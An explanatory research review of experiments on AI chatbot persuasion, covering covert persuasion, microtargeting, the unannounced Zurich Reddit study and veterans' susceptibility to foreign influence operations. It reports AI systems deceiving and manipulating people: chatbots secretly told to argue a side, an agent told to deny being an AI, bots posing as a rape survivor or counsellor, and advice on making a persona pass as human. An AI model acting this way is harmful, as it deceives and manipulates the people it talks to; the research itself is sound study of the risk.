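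An average shift of nine points on a 100-point scale can come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Some researchers therefore report the change in the share of people who support something. Others report the shift in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, a nine-point shift is 0.3 standard deviations. Journalists often call all of these measures "points".

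### Propaganda articles and presidential candidates

Early experiments tested articles instead of conversations. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment from December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote new articles on the subjects of six articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Iran or Russia. The experiment surveyed 8,221 American adults. Among people who had read nothing on a subject, 24.4 percent agreed with the article's main claim, compared with 47.4 percent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 percent of those who read GPT-3's version.

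Agreement reached 52.7 percent when the researchers gave GPT-3 better instructions and used the best of three articles on each subject. But they picked the best articles by looking at the survey results, which a propagandist would not have in advance. The effects are large for one short article, probably because few Americans had a view on questions such as whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall. The researchers also asked for opinions right after people read the articles. Wack and colleagues later compared articles from a real propaganda site and also found the AI-assisted ones about as persuasive as the older ones.

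Preferences between presidential candidates are harder to change. In late summer 2024, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans rate their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, then talk for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported one of them. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over two. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives similar numbers but attributes the larger shift to Harris supporters. AEI, a Washington think tank, agrees with Smithsonian and puts the larger shift at about four times the average effect of the political advertisements researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. Rand told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect".

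The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where opinions shifted by about ten points. One possible reason for the smaller shift in the United States is that nearly every American already had a settled opinion of Trump. Science News reports that the American effects were weaker but still evident a month later.

The choice of model makes some difference. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe a larger experiment in which nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 points to its effect. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's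 Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

It is less certain that the back-and-forth of a conversation is what persuades people. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive exchanges with an AI model on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message from the same kind of model.

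### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared AI with human persuaders. It measured the difference using Hedges' g, which is the average result for AI minus the average result for humans, divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled value was 0.02 (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), so on average neither AI nor humans were clearly more persuasive.

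The value can be near zero even when AI persuades people, if humans persuade them about as well. In Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, one of the seven, the GPT-3 articles raised agreement by 19 percentage points, and the human-written articles did about as well.

The 12 estimates also varied widely around the average, and about 76 percent of this variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues could explain most of it by considering the model, the subject and the format together, and in that analysis conversations were more persuasive than single messages. But an analysis of so few estimates can fit almost anything, and this one also implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Their search ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 estimates came from those two old models.

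Newer models are more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions, typically for 14 minutes. The study's 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the questions, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned to train against the AI that had out-persuaded them.

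| Human persuaders | Their effect on a 100-point scale | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it said more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups the number of claims closely predicted the persuasive effect. Accuracy mattered much less, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was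 almost unrelated to the number of false claims.

An operator who wants a chatbot to pass as a veteran has to slow it down and shorten its messages, because sending 300 words in under a second would reveal that it isn't human. These limits reduce its effect to about that of a coached debater, which is still twice that of the randomly chosen online workers. The operator can also run thousands of such conversations at once.

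The fourth experiment measured behaviour through real but very small donations. Participants got a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers measured both support for a petition and whether people signed it. The kinds of AI conversation that raised support most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so an operator who wants people to act can't assume that changing their opinions will lead them to do so.

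### How much is left after months

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 people answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

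This makes a single conversation of little use to an operator who wants a lasting change in what veterans think of an alliance or an institution. It hardly matters to an operator who writes in the last week before an election and only needs the change to last until the vote. An operator could also hold repeated conversations, but these experiments do not show whether their effects add up, because the researchers measured each argument after a single conversation.

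### Paid attention

Researchers paid the participants in nearly all of these studies to hold the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues paid about £12 an hour. A stranger who messages a veteran has to hold the veteran's attention for 14 minutes without paying, and most strangers won't manage it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. The usual experiment guarantees that participants receive the message and measures whether they accept it.

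Suppose an operator writes to 100,000 people and one in 100 stays for a full conversation. If support among those 1,000 people rises by 21 percentage points, the largest rise in these experiments, the operator gains 210 supporters that day. If 14 percent of the effect remains after several months, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the operator keeps about 30 of them. The one-in-100 rate is a guess, and it affects the result more than anything about the model does.

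Participants also know they are in a study, and some may give the answer they think the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness would not last for months. Their argument is good for the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't show how much of the other 11 was a real change of mind that faded.

Each participant in these studies heard one side from one partner and then answered the questions, without anyone else arguing back. In a veterans' Facebook group, other members would reply to a false claim about benefits, and someone who read it might ask their spouse or local veterans' organisation. None of the studies specifically recruited veterans, so veterans may respond differently.

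### Eight weeks with an altered chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to measure both whether people receive persuasive messages and whether they accept them. They built a chatbot service that looked and worked like commercial ones and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Fewer than one in 1,000 enrolled, 4,423 in total. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the service.

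The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot. Another 632 did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The remaining 1,422 used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. The instructions limited the argument to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. Participants received $4 for each week in which they held ten conversations, on any topic they liked.

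The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits into conversations about jobs and money. But after five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then put an economics news story and some suggested topics on everyone's home page, and by the end 60 percent of the group had seen a mention. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 percent of its conversations with this group.

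| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical number of words in sentences about basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

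The true effect behind the one-point figure could easily be zero. The combined measure of 0.034 standard deviations is more precise and just distinguishable from zero by the test the researchers chose in advance. An effect that small might matter if a company with a hundred million users altered its chatbot before a close election, but not if an operator reached only a few thousand veterans.

Part of the tenfold difference arose because many people never received the argument. The share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side was 51 percentage points higher in the covert group. If the whole effect came through those conversations, the effect on the people who had them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is double the original figure but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the remaining difference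 comes from the argument itself being weaker.

The effect was probably weak partly because the covert arguments were short and interrupted conversations about something else. It may also have worn off. The effect was about 0.10 standard deviations among people who had a conversation suitable for raising basic income within 24 hours of the final survey. However, the researchers thought of this comparison afterwards, and people had selected themselves into the group by what they talked about. More exposure did not seem to increase the effect. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive arguments as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

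An earlier trial on the same service shows that secrecy alone does not explain the result. The researchers told participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and secretly instructed the chatbot either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. People who got the one-sided version moved 0.17 standard deviations in its direction, about half the effect of the open conversation about basic income. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03, too small to detect, after about nine. Hiding the chatbot's purpose therefore does not greatly hinder persuasion if the target is already discussing the right subject at length.

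Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the main one but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. How long the 21-point shift lasted is therefore unknown.

The covert group was slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased or to say that it was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it, though they used it as much as the others during the eight weeks. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company must choose between arguing too rarely to have much effect and arguing often enough for users to object.

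Foreign operators seldom control the chatbots that veterans use for tasks such as taxes, but they could build a free one that helps with disability claims. Almost every conversation would then offer an opportunity to criticise the government's treatment of veterans, which would avoid much of the difficulty Velez and colleagues had in delivering their argument. This approach would not help an operator who wanted to change veterans' opinions about Taiwan, which has little to do with disability claims.

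### What an operator gains by hiding the purpose

Participants in Lin's election experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. If a warning makes people resist, a deceptive operator could change opinions more than those results suggest.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a persuasive chatbot on 1,500 British adults, using policy questions on which earlier participants had been easy to persuade. When participants saw no notice about the chatbot, it moved their opinions 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated made no difference, no doubt because nearly everyone could already tell. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

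*Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment on belief in conspiracy theories that had a different result. Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and their belief still fell by about nine points. The two findings are compatible because that warning is not very alarming, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants read that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim of persuading them. A veteran who discovers that his correspondent is a foreign agent with an invented service record has learned something much worse, so a good part of an operation's effect may depend on his never finding out.

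### The fake comrade

The covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment was meant to argue without participants noticing. A fake comrade only has to conceal his identity, so he can argue openly and bring up politics himself. Veterans expect their friends to have opinions and won't stop talking to him because he seems biased. The one-point result is therefore not an upper limit on such a persona's effect. The 21-point result may not be one either, since those participants were talking to a machine they had no reason to like, and a friend of several months might be more convincing. However, the fake friend has to write short messages at human speed, and the veteran can stop replying whenever he is bored.

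No published experiment has tested whether an AI can change people's political opinions by befriending them first. An ethics board would be reluctant to allow a study that deceived people about a friendship for weeks and then used it to change their politics.

The closest test is a study of romance scams. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people chat on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, both supposedly human. One was a person and the other was an AI agent instructed to deny being an AI. Participants trusted the AI more. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46 percent complied with the AI's request, compared with 18 percent for the human's.

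That is about ten people against four, and the two partners recommended different apps, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training rather than professional scammers. Still, Hamas operatives had the same goal of getting Israeli soldiers to install an app. To test political persuasion, researchers would have to give the persona a service record, extend the friendship, and compare the participants' opinions with those of people whose new friend never mentioned politics.

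## Experiments on what tailoring a message adds

In most persuasion experiments, the chatbot has no information about the user except what they type. An operator who has bought a sailor's records or read her posts starts with much more. How much this helps depends on how much better a tailored message works than a good generic one, and in the largest experiment so far, the difference was less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

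Experiments on tailoring should compare a tailored message with the best generic one, because almost any competent message moves opinion a little. Suppose average support for a policy is 50 among people who read nothing, 58 among people who read a well-written generic message, and 59 among people who read a version written for them. The tailored message raises support by nine points, but tailoring accounts for only one of them. Researchers who compare the tailored message with no message will attribute all nine to tailoring. Comparing it with a message written for somebody else can also overstate what tailoring adds, since a message that fits badly may do worse than a generic one.

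### An 81 percent rise in the odds

A widely quoted figure for a large gain from tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, 900 people in the United States debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

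When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that a participant finished in closer agreement with the opponent were 81.2 percent higher than in debates between two people. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Raising the odds by 81.2 percent would increase a 50 percent chance to about 64 percent, a 30 percent chance to about 44 percent, and a 10 percent chance to about 17 percent.

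Even 14 points is too much to credit to the six facts, because the comparison group was debating a human. GPT-4 without the facts had odds 21.9 percent higher than the human debaters. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, so the facts raised the odds by 48.7 percent, which would take a 50 percent chance to 60 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that increase runs from −2.9 to +127.6 percent, so a 50 percent chance could have become anything from 49 to 69 percent.

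The original article described this difference as statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that they had miscalculated and that the correct value was 0.07. They now say this comparison alone can't establish that personal data gave GPT-4 any additional advantage. Their best estimate is still a sizeable gain, but the experiment, with only 150 debates for each kind of opponent, was too small to confirm it.

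It is also unclear how the facts would have helped. GPT-4's writing style was almost the same with and without them, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that the facts changed which arguments it chose. Human debaters who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to use them.

### Matching a message to a personality

In theory, tailoring works because people pay more attention to a message that seems to be about them. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (2026) summarises earlier research in which messages that fitted a reader's personality, motives or identity seemed more relevant and so were more persuasive. If that is right, mentioning military service should help persuade a veteran.

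*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people in total. Messages that ChatGPT matched to a recipient's psychological profile were significantly more influential than non-personalized messages.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested ten political advertisements that had run on Facebook in Britain. A language model scored each advertisement for its appeal to people high in openness, a personality trait marked by curiosity and a taste for new ideas. The researchers converted these scores and participants' own openness scores to standard deviations from the average, then measured the gap between them. The smaller the gap, the closer the match. In samples of 440 and 804 people, participants rated closer matches as more persuasive.

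This is good evidence that fit affects how people judge a message. But an advertisement two units away fits that reader poorly, so the result doesn't show that a matched advertisement beats a strong one meant for everybody. Ratings are also a weaker measure than opinions, because someone can call an advertisement persuasive without being persuaded.

The same caution applies to a study described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Rogiers, Noels and colleagues (2024). AI replies that drew on a Reddit user's posting history were rated more likely than generic AI replies to bring a hostile user back to civil discussion, but these ratings are guesses about what the hostile user would do.

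### GPT-4 with and without a profile

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, made the comparison that the personality studies mostly lacked. They built a web application that put each participant's answers about demographics and politics into GPT-4's instructions so that it could write that person a message during the survey. In a blog post, they explained that a 28-year-old non-religious liberal woman with a degree would get a very different message than a 61-year-old religious conservative man who had only finished high school would.

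One experiment with 8,587 participants tested messages written by GPT-4 on four political issues. Both tailored and generic messages changed opinions, but the tailored ones were no more persuasive. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader, or different ones, made no difference. Argyle and colleagues also found that customized messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

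One explanation Hackenburg and Margetts suggested was that the most persuasive case for a policy may depend much more on the policy than on the reader. Another was that GPT-4 may misrepresent what narrow demographic groups believe, which could easily happen with veterans. For example, a model that writes to every veteran as if to an older conservative man will write badly to a woman who left the Army at 26.

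Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality studies, objected that this one result did not show that AI tailoring fails. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model with one way of prompting it, and said their finding might be a lower bound on what later models could do.

### The largest test

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) later tested several ways of using personal data in a much bigger experiment, the study of 19 models and 707 political issues mentioned earlier. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, they count 76,977 participants across three studies. Some people took part more than once, and the published version lists 42,357 different individuals.

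The participants were all British adults. Between December 2024 and May 2025, each rated a political position from 0 to 100, and those in the main treatment groups then discussed it with one of the models, which followed one of eight persuasion strategies. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fixed payment, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. This is some evidence that an operator could keep people talking, though these participants had already agreed to take a paid survey.

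The researchers used personal data in three ways. In the first study, they gave the model the participant's rating of the position and written reasons. In the second, they trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with those answers and nine other facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how much the issue mattered. The third method used a reward model, a second AI system that predicts how persuasive each possible reply will be so that the chatbot can send the best one. This system also received the participant's personal information about half of the time.

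On average, personalization added 0.43 points to the chatbots' persuasive effect (95 percent confidence interval, 0.22 to 0.64). The effect without it was 8.5 points, so personalization made the chatbots about 5 percent more persuasive. None of the three personalization methods added more than one point. Several other changes had much larger effects.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Newer training for GPT-4o, at about the same size | 3.5 |
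| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of open models | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power | 1.6 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of companies' own models | 0.6 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |

The first row compares versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025. The second row conflicts with Argyle and colleagues' finding that conversation offered no clear benefit. The British experiment was large enough to settle whether conversation has an immediate benefit, at least in this setting.

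The reward model's most striking result was raising the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, from about six points to nine, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training open models only to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added almost nothing. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg stressed that very small, widely available models can match huge proprietary ones. AI companies can't monitor operators who run such models themselves.

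The most effective of the eight strategies was giving the participant plenty of facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies designed to suit the listener, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than that basic instruction. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the audience's own moral values, and deep canvassing draws out a person's views before offering any arguments. Because moral reframing is a kind of tailoring, its poor result is further evidence against a large gain from tailoring, although a human might use the technique better than these models did.

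The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they called information density. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. By that measure, tailoring messages to the participant added about as much persuasion as one or two more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect among all the versions they tested, and 75 percent among models that their own developers had trained for conversation.

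The models made more mistakes when they made more claims. Across all the conversations, fact-checking software rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, and professional fact-checkers largely agreed with its scores on a sample. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 percent, which works out to nine or ten false claims per conversation. The reward model also made the open models about two percentage points less accurate.

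The false claims seem to be a by-product of saying so much. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made somewhat more false claims but was no more persuasive. An operator therefore has little to gain from telling a chatbot to lie about veterans' benefits, but a chatbot that argues about benefits at length will probably say false things anyway.

Finally, the researchers used the data to predict which combinations of model, training, instructions and personal data would work best. The 500 conversations predicted to be the most persuasive had an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among participants who initially disagreed. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims each, and 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

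### Advertisements, donations and heartbeats

Several newer experiments have tested tailored messages in other settings, but some can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of good writing.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies comparing advertisements by AI and by human experts. In the first, 400 people compared advertisements tailored to personality, and the result was a tie, with the AI versions chosen 51.1 percent of the time. In the second, 800 other people compared advertisements built on general appeals, such as an expert's endorsement or a product's popularity, and preferred the AI version 59.1 percent of the time. Neither study compared a tailored AI advertisement with a generic AI one.

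Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, based their expected effect size on the 81.2 percent figure from Salvi and colleagues. They gave 835 people texts on ten divisive issues and tailored all the AI texts to the reader's profile. GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. A small open model did better after the researchers trained it on persuasive arguments. The experiment can't show what tailoring added because it had no generic persuasive text for comparison, but it does show that tailoring a text to the reader's profile doesn't guarantee any effect.

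*Tailored Truths* (2025) tested personal data and invented statistics in debates. The chatbot that used only personal data was less persuasive than both an ordinary debating chatbot and a written argument. A system that combined personal data with the statistics was the most persuasive. Personal data may therefore be more useful for choosing or presenting evidence than as a substitute for it.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, measured real donations. They sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, then showed each person six short posts from cancer charities. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the person's group, and some were tailored to people with the opposite traits. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal written for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. GPT-4.5 wrote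 half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Participants could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it.

The first experiment, with 658 people, found no significant advantage for tailored posts over generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, the average tailored post received 13.7 percent of the bonus and the average generic post 11.1 percent, counting human and AI posts together. The difference is statistically reliable but amounts to only about a quarter of a cent. Participants in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7.

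Posts that GPT-4.5 tailored to the opposite kind of person did some harm, scoring 4.55. On those ratings, an operator with even a few bad profiles would do better to send everyone the generic post. The harm was smaller in the second experiment, where wrongly tailored posts raised almost as much in donations as generic ones. The profiles in the experiment were also wrong about nearly everything, whereas a data broker's record is more likely to have one or two mistakes. Such mistakes were common in the files the Duke team bought, though.

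*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested tailoring based on people's physical reactions instead of a profile. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while a chatbot argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received these measurements, with instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Across the whole experiment, people moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of the 47 conversations where it received the measurements and 12 of the 46 where it didn't.

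The difference is large, but the experiment was very small. The heart-rate data may not explain the difference, because the ordinary chatbot received neither the data nor the instructions to adapt. The adaptive chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more statements, which might have made it more persuasive regardless of the person's heart rate. To separate these effects, the researchers would need to give the chatbot the same instructions with another person's heart rate. A foreign operator who writes to a veteran on Facebook is currently unlikely to have the veteran's heart-rate data.

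### The unannounced experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided using paid, forewarned participants by telling no one about their experiment. From late 2024 to early 2025, they ran accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose view changes, even partly, awards the commenter a mark called a delta. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models.

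One version of the system saw only the post it was replying to. Another also received a language model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their Reddit history. A third was trained on comments that had earned deltas. According to the researchers' draft, the personalized comments earned a delta about 18 percent of the time, the generic ones 17 percent, and those from the third version 9 percent. Human commenters earned one about 3 percent of the time.

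The comparison with humans is weak, since many people on Reddit reply with little effort. The comparison between personalized and generic comments is the right one, and it took place among people who chose to argue. The one-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. The researchers never published the study, so outsiders have not been able to examine the data properly. People who post on Change My View have also invited others to persuade them, unlike most veterans who get a message from a stranger.

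The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had finished, and made it public in April 2025. They objected that it had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI and had manipulated people who never agreed to take part. Some accounts had claimed to be a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment before posting it, that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment, and that the public needed to know what malicious users could do. The university formally warned the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team agreed not to publish.

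The invented identities are an ethical problem and make the results harder to interpret. If a comment claimed relevant personal experience, the user may have awarded the delta for that claim instead of the argument. Someone posing as a veteran would use the same kind of deception, but the experiment wasn't designed to measure how much it helped.

### Why the results differ

The results conflict less when they are expressed in the same units. Multiplying the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by √3/π, or about 0.55, converts it into standard deviations. The 48.7 percent gain in odds in the corrected debate study then becomes 0.22 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.45. If opinions in the large British experiment had a standard deviation of 30 points, its gain of 0.43 points is about 0.014 standard deviations. That is far below the debate study's best estimate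 but inside its confidence interval, so the two results are compatible, though the British experiment measured the gain much more precisely.

The strength of the generic message probably matters too. In the debate study, GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage. With so little space, it may help to know which argument the reader is likely to care about. The British chatbots could make a dozen arguments and let the participant respond to whichever seemed relevant. An operator posing as a veteran has to write short messages to seem human, so his situation may be closer to the debate study. This explanation is plausible but untested. The charity posts were also short, at no more than 280 characters, but tailoring helped in only one of the two donation experiments.

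Knowing about someone in advance is also less useful in a conversation. The "generic" British chatbots still read and answered what each participant wrote, which is tailoring in the ordinary sense. If a veteran explains in his second message that he distrusts the Department of Veterans Affairs because it lost his claim, an operator doesn't need a data broker to learn that. Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from prior knowledge in single messages either, although it should matter more there because the writer gets no reply to learn from.

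Most of these experiments used little personal data. Millions of people share the same age, party and education, and even the British participants' written reasons covered only one issue. An operator who has read years of a soldier's posts may know about his divorce, the friend who died in his unit and the sergeant he blames. No experiment described here gave a model that kind of history. The Zurich team came closest, but its system reduced each person's posts to a few demographic guesses before writing. These results are therefore good evidence against a large gain from basic demographics, but much weaker evidence about the gain from intimate knowledge.

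The experiments also don't test two ways an operator could use personal data before any argument begins. An operator can look for the subject on which a particular soldier is wavering, but in the experiments the researchers chose the topic. An operator could also use the data to get people to engage, but the participants had already agreed to read the message. If only 1 percent of the people an operator writes to stay for a conversation, adding 0.43 points to the effect of each conversation increases the total effect by about 5 percent. If mentioning a person's old ship raises that share to 2 percent, the total doubles. Nobody has measured whether it would, but a purchased service record seems most likely to be useful for getting people to stay.

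The debate study, the British experiment and the charity experiments did not include military service among their personal facts. In a direct test, researchers would recruit veterans and have the same model write to all of them, using the person's branch, unit and deployments in half of the messages and none of these in the other half. They would also need to vary separately whether the sender claimed to be a veteran, since a message that mentions the right unit might work because it suits the reader or because it makes the sender seem to have served there.

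## Whether veterans and service members are easier to persuade

No published experiment seems to have tested whether the same message persuades veterans more than it persuades other people. Surveys give little sign that veterans believe false or extreme claims more often than other Americans do, but these surveys can't show how easily beliefs change.

### The case for special vulnerability

Much of the argument that veterans are easier to persuade rests on their sense of belonging to a group. CSIS described Russian operators appealing to this shared identity, accusing liberal veterans of disloyalty to the group and pushing conservative ones towards the far right, isolating both. Fraudsters exploit the same bond. AARP's lead fraud researcher told Seyler (2017) that con men he had interviewed thought the best way to cheat a veteran was to pretend to be one.

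An operator can build messages around the grievances of veterans and service members. START's *Recruiting from the Ranks* (2023), from a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, examined Telegram posts from just after the American withdrawal from Afghanistan and the Pentagon's order that troops be vaccinated against COVID-19. In these posts, white supremacist and anti-government groups tied complaints that were common among troops, and often genuine, to their own ideology.

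Leaving the service can also be lonely. RAND (2023), a research organisation that has surveyed veterans' views, suggests that extremist groups can offer new veterans company and a sense of purpose. VVF's *Our Campaigns*, a page from a veterans' campaign group, describes older veterans as especially susceptible because of a widening gap in media literacy.

These arguments are plausible, but they don't all apply to the same people. A 24-year-old who left the Army last month may be lonely but very good at spotting fake accounts, while a 78-year-old Vietnam veteran may have a full social life but be bad at spotting them. Some of the supposed weaknesses can also be protective. Goldsmith recognised the impostor page's recycled budget story because he followed veterans' grievances closely, and members of a tight-knit unit can ask each other whether anyone remembers a newcomer. CSIS itself wrote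 that the groups Russia targets are not inherently predisposed to fall for disinformation.

In the 2026 thesis *When sheepdogs become wolves*, Pong tried to measure these traits in 464 American and Canadian veterans and 464 civilians. Veterans scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on group identity. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen veteran would outscore a randomly chosen civilian about 56 percent of the time, so the two groups overlap almost completely. Veterans were also more ready to take action, but the thesis's summary reports no difference in social alienation, although the isolation argument would predict one. Pong measured traits that might make someone vulnerable to a false story, not whether the participants believed one.

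### Targeted, exposed and persuaded

An operator targets people by choosing to send them something. They are exposed if they see it, and persuaded if it changes what they think or do. The Internet Research Agency's ad for "Veterans Come First" had a target audience but no impressions, so nobody was exposed to it. Many people who saw the agency's other ads presumably kept their existing opinions.

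A group that recruiters approach more often can seem easier to persuade even when it isn't. Suppose an extremist organisation approaches 1,000 veterans and 500 similar civilians, and one in 100 of each agrees to join. The organisation gains ten veterans and five civilians, although the two groups were equally easy to persuade. A former leader of the neo-Nazi National Socialist Movement told RAND researchers that the movement had recruited around military bases and even reorganised itself to appeal to veterans.

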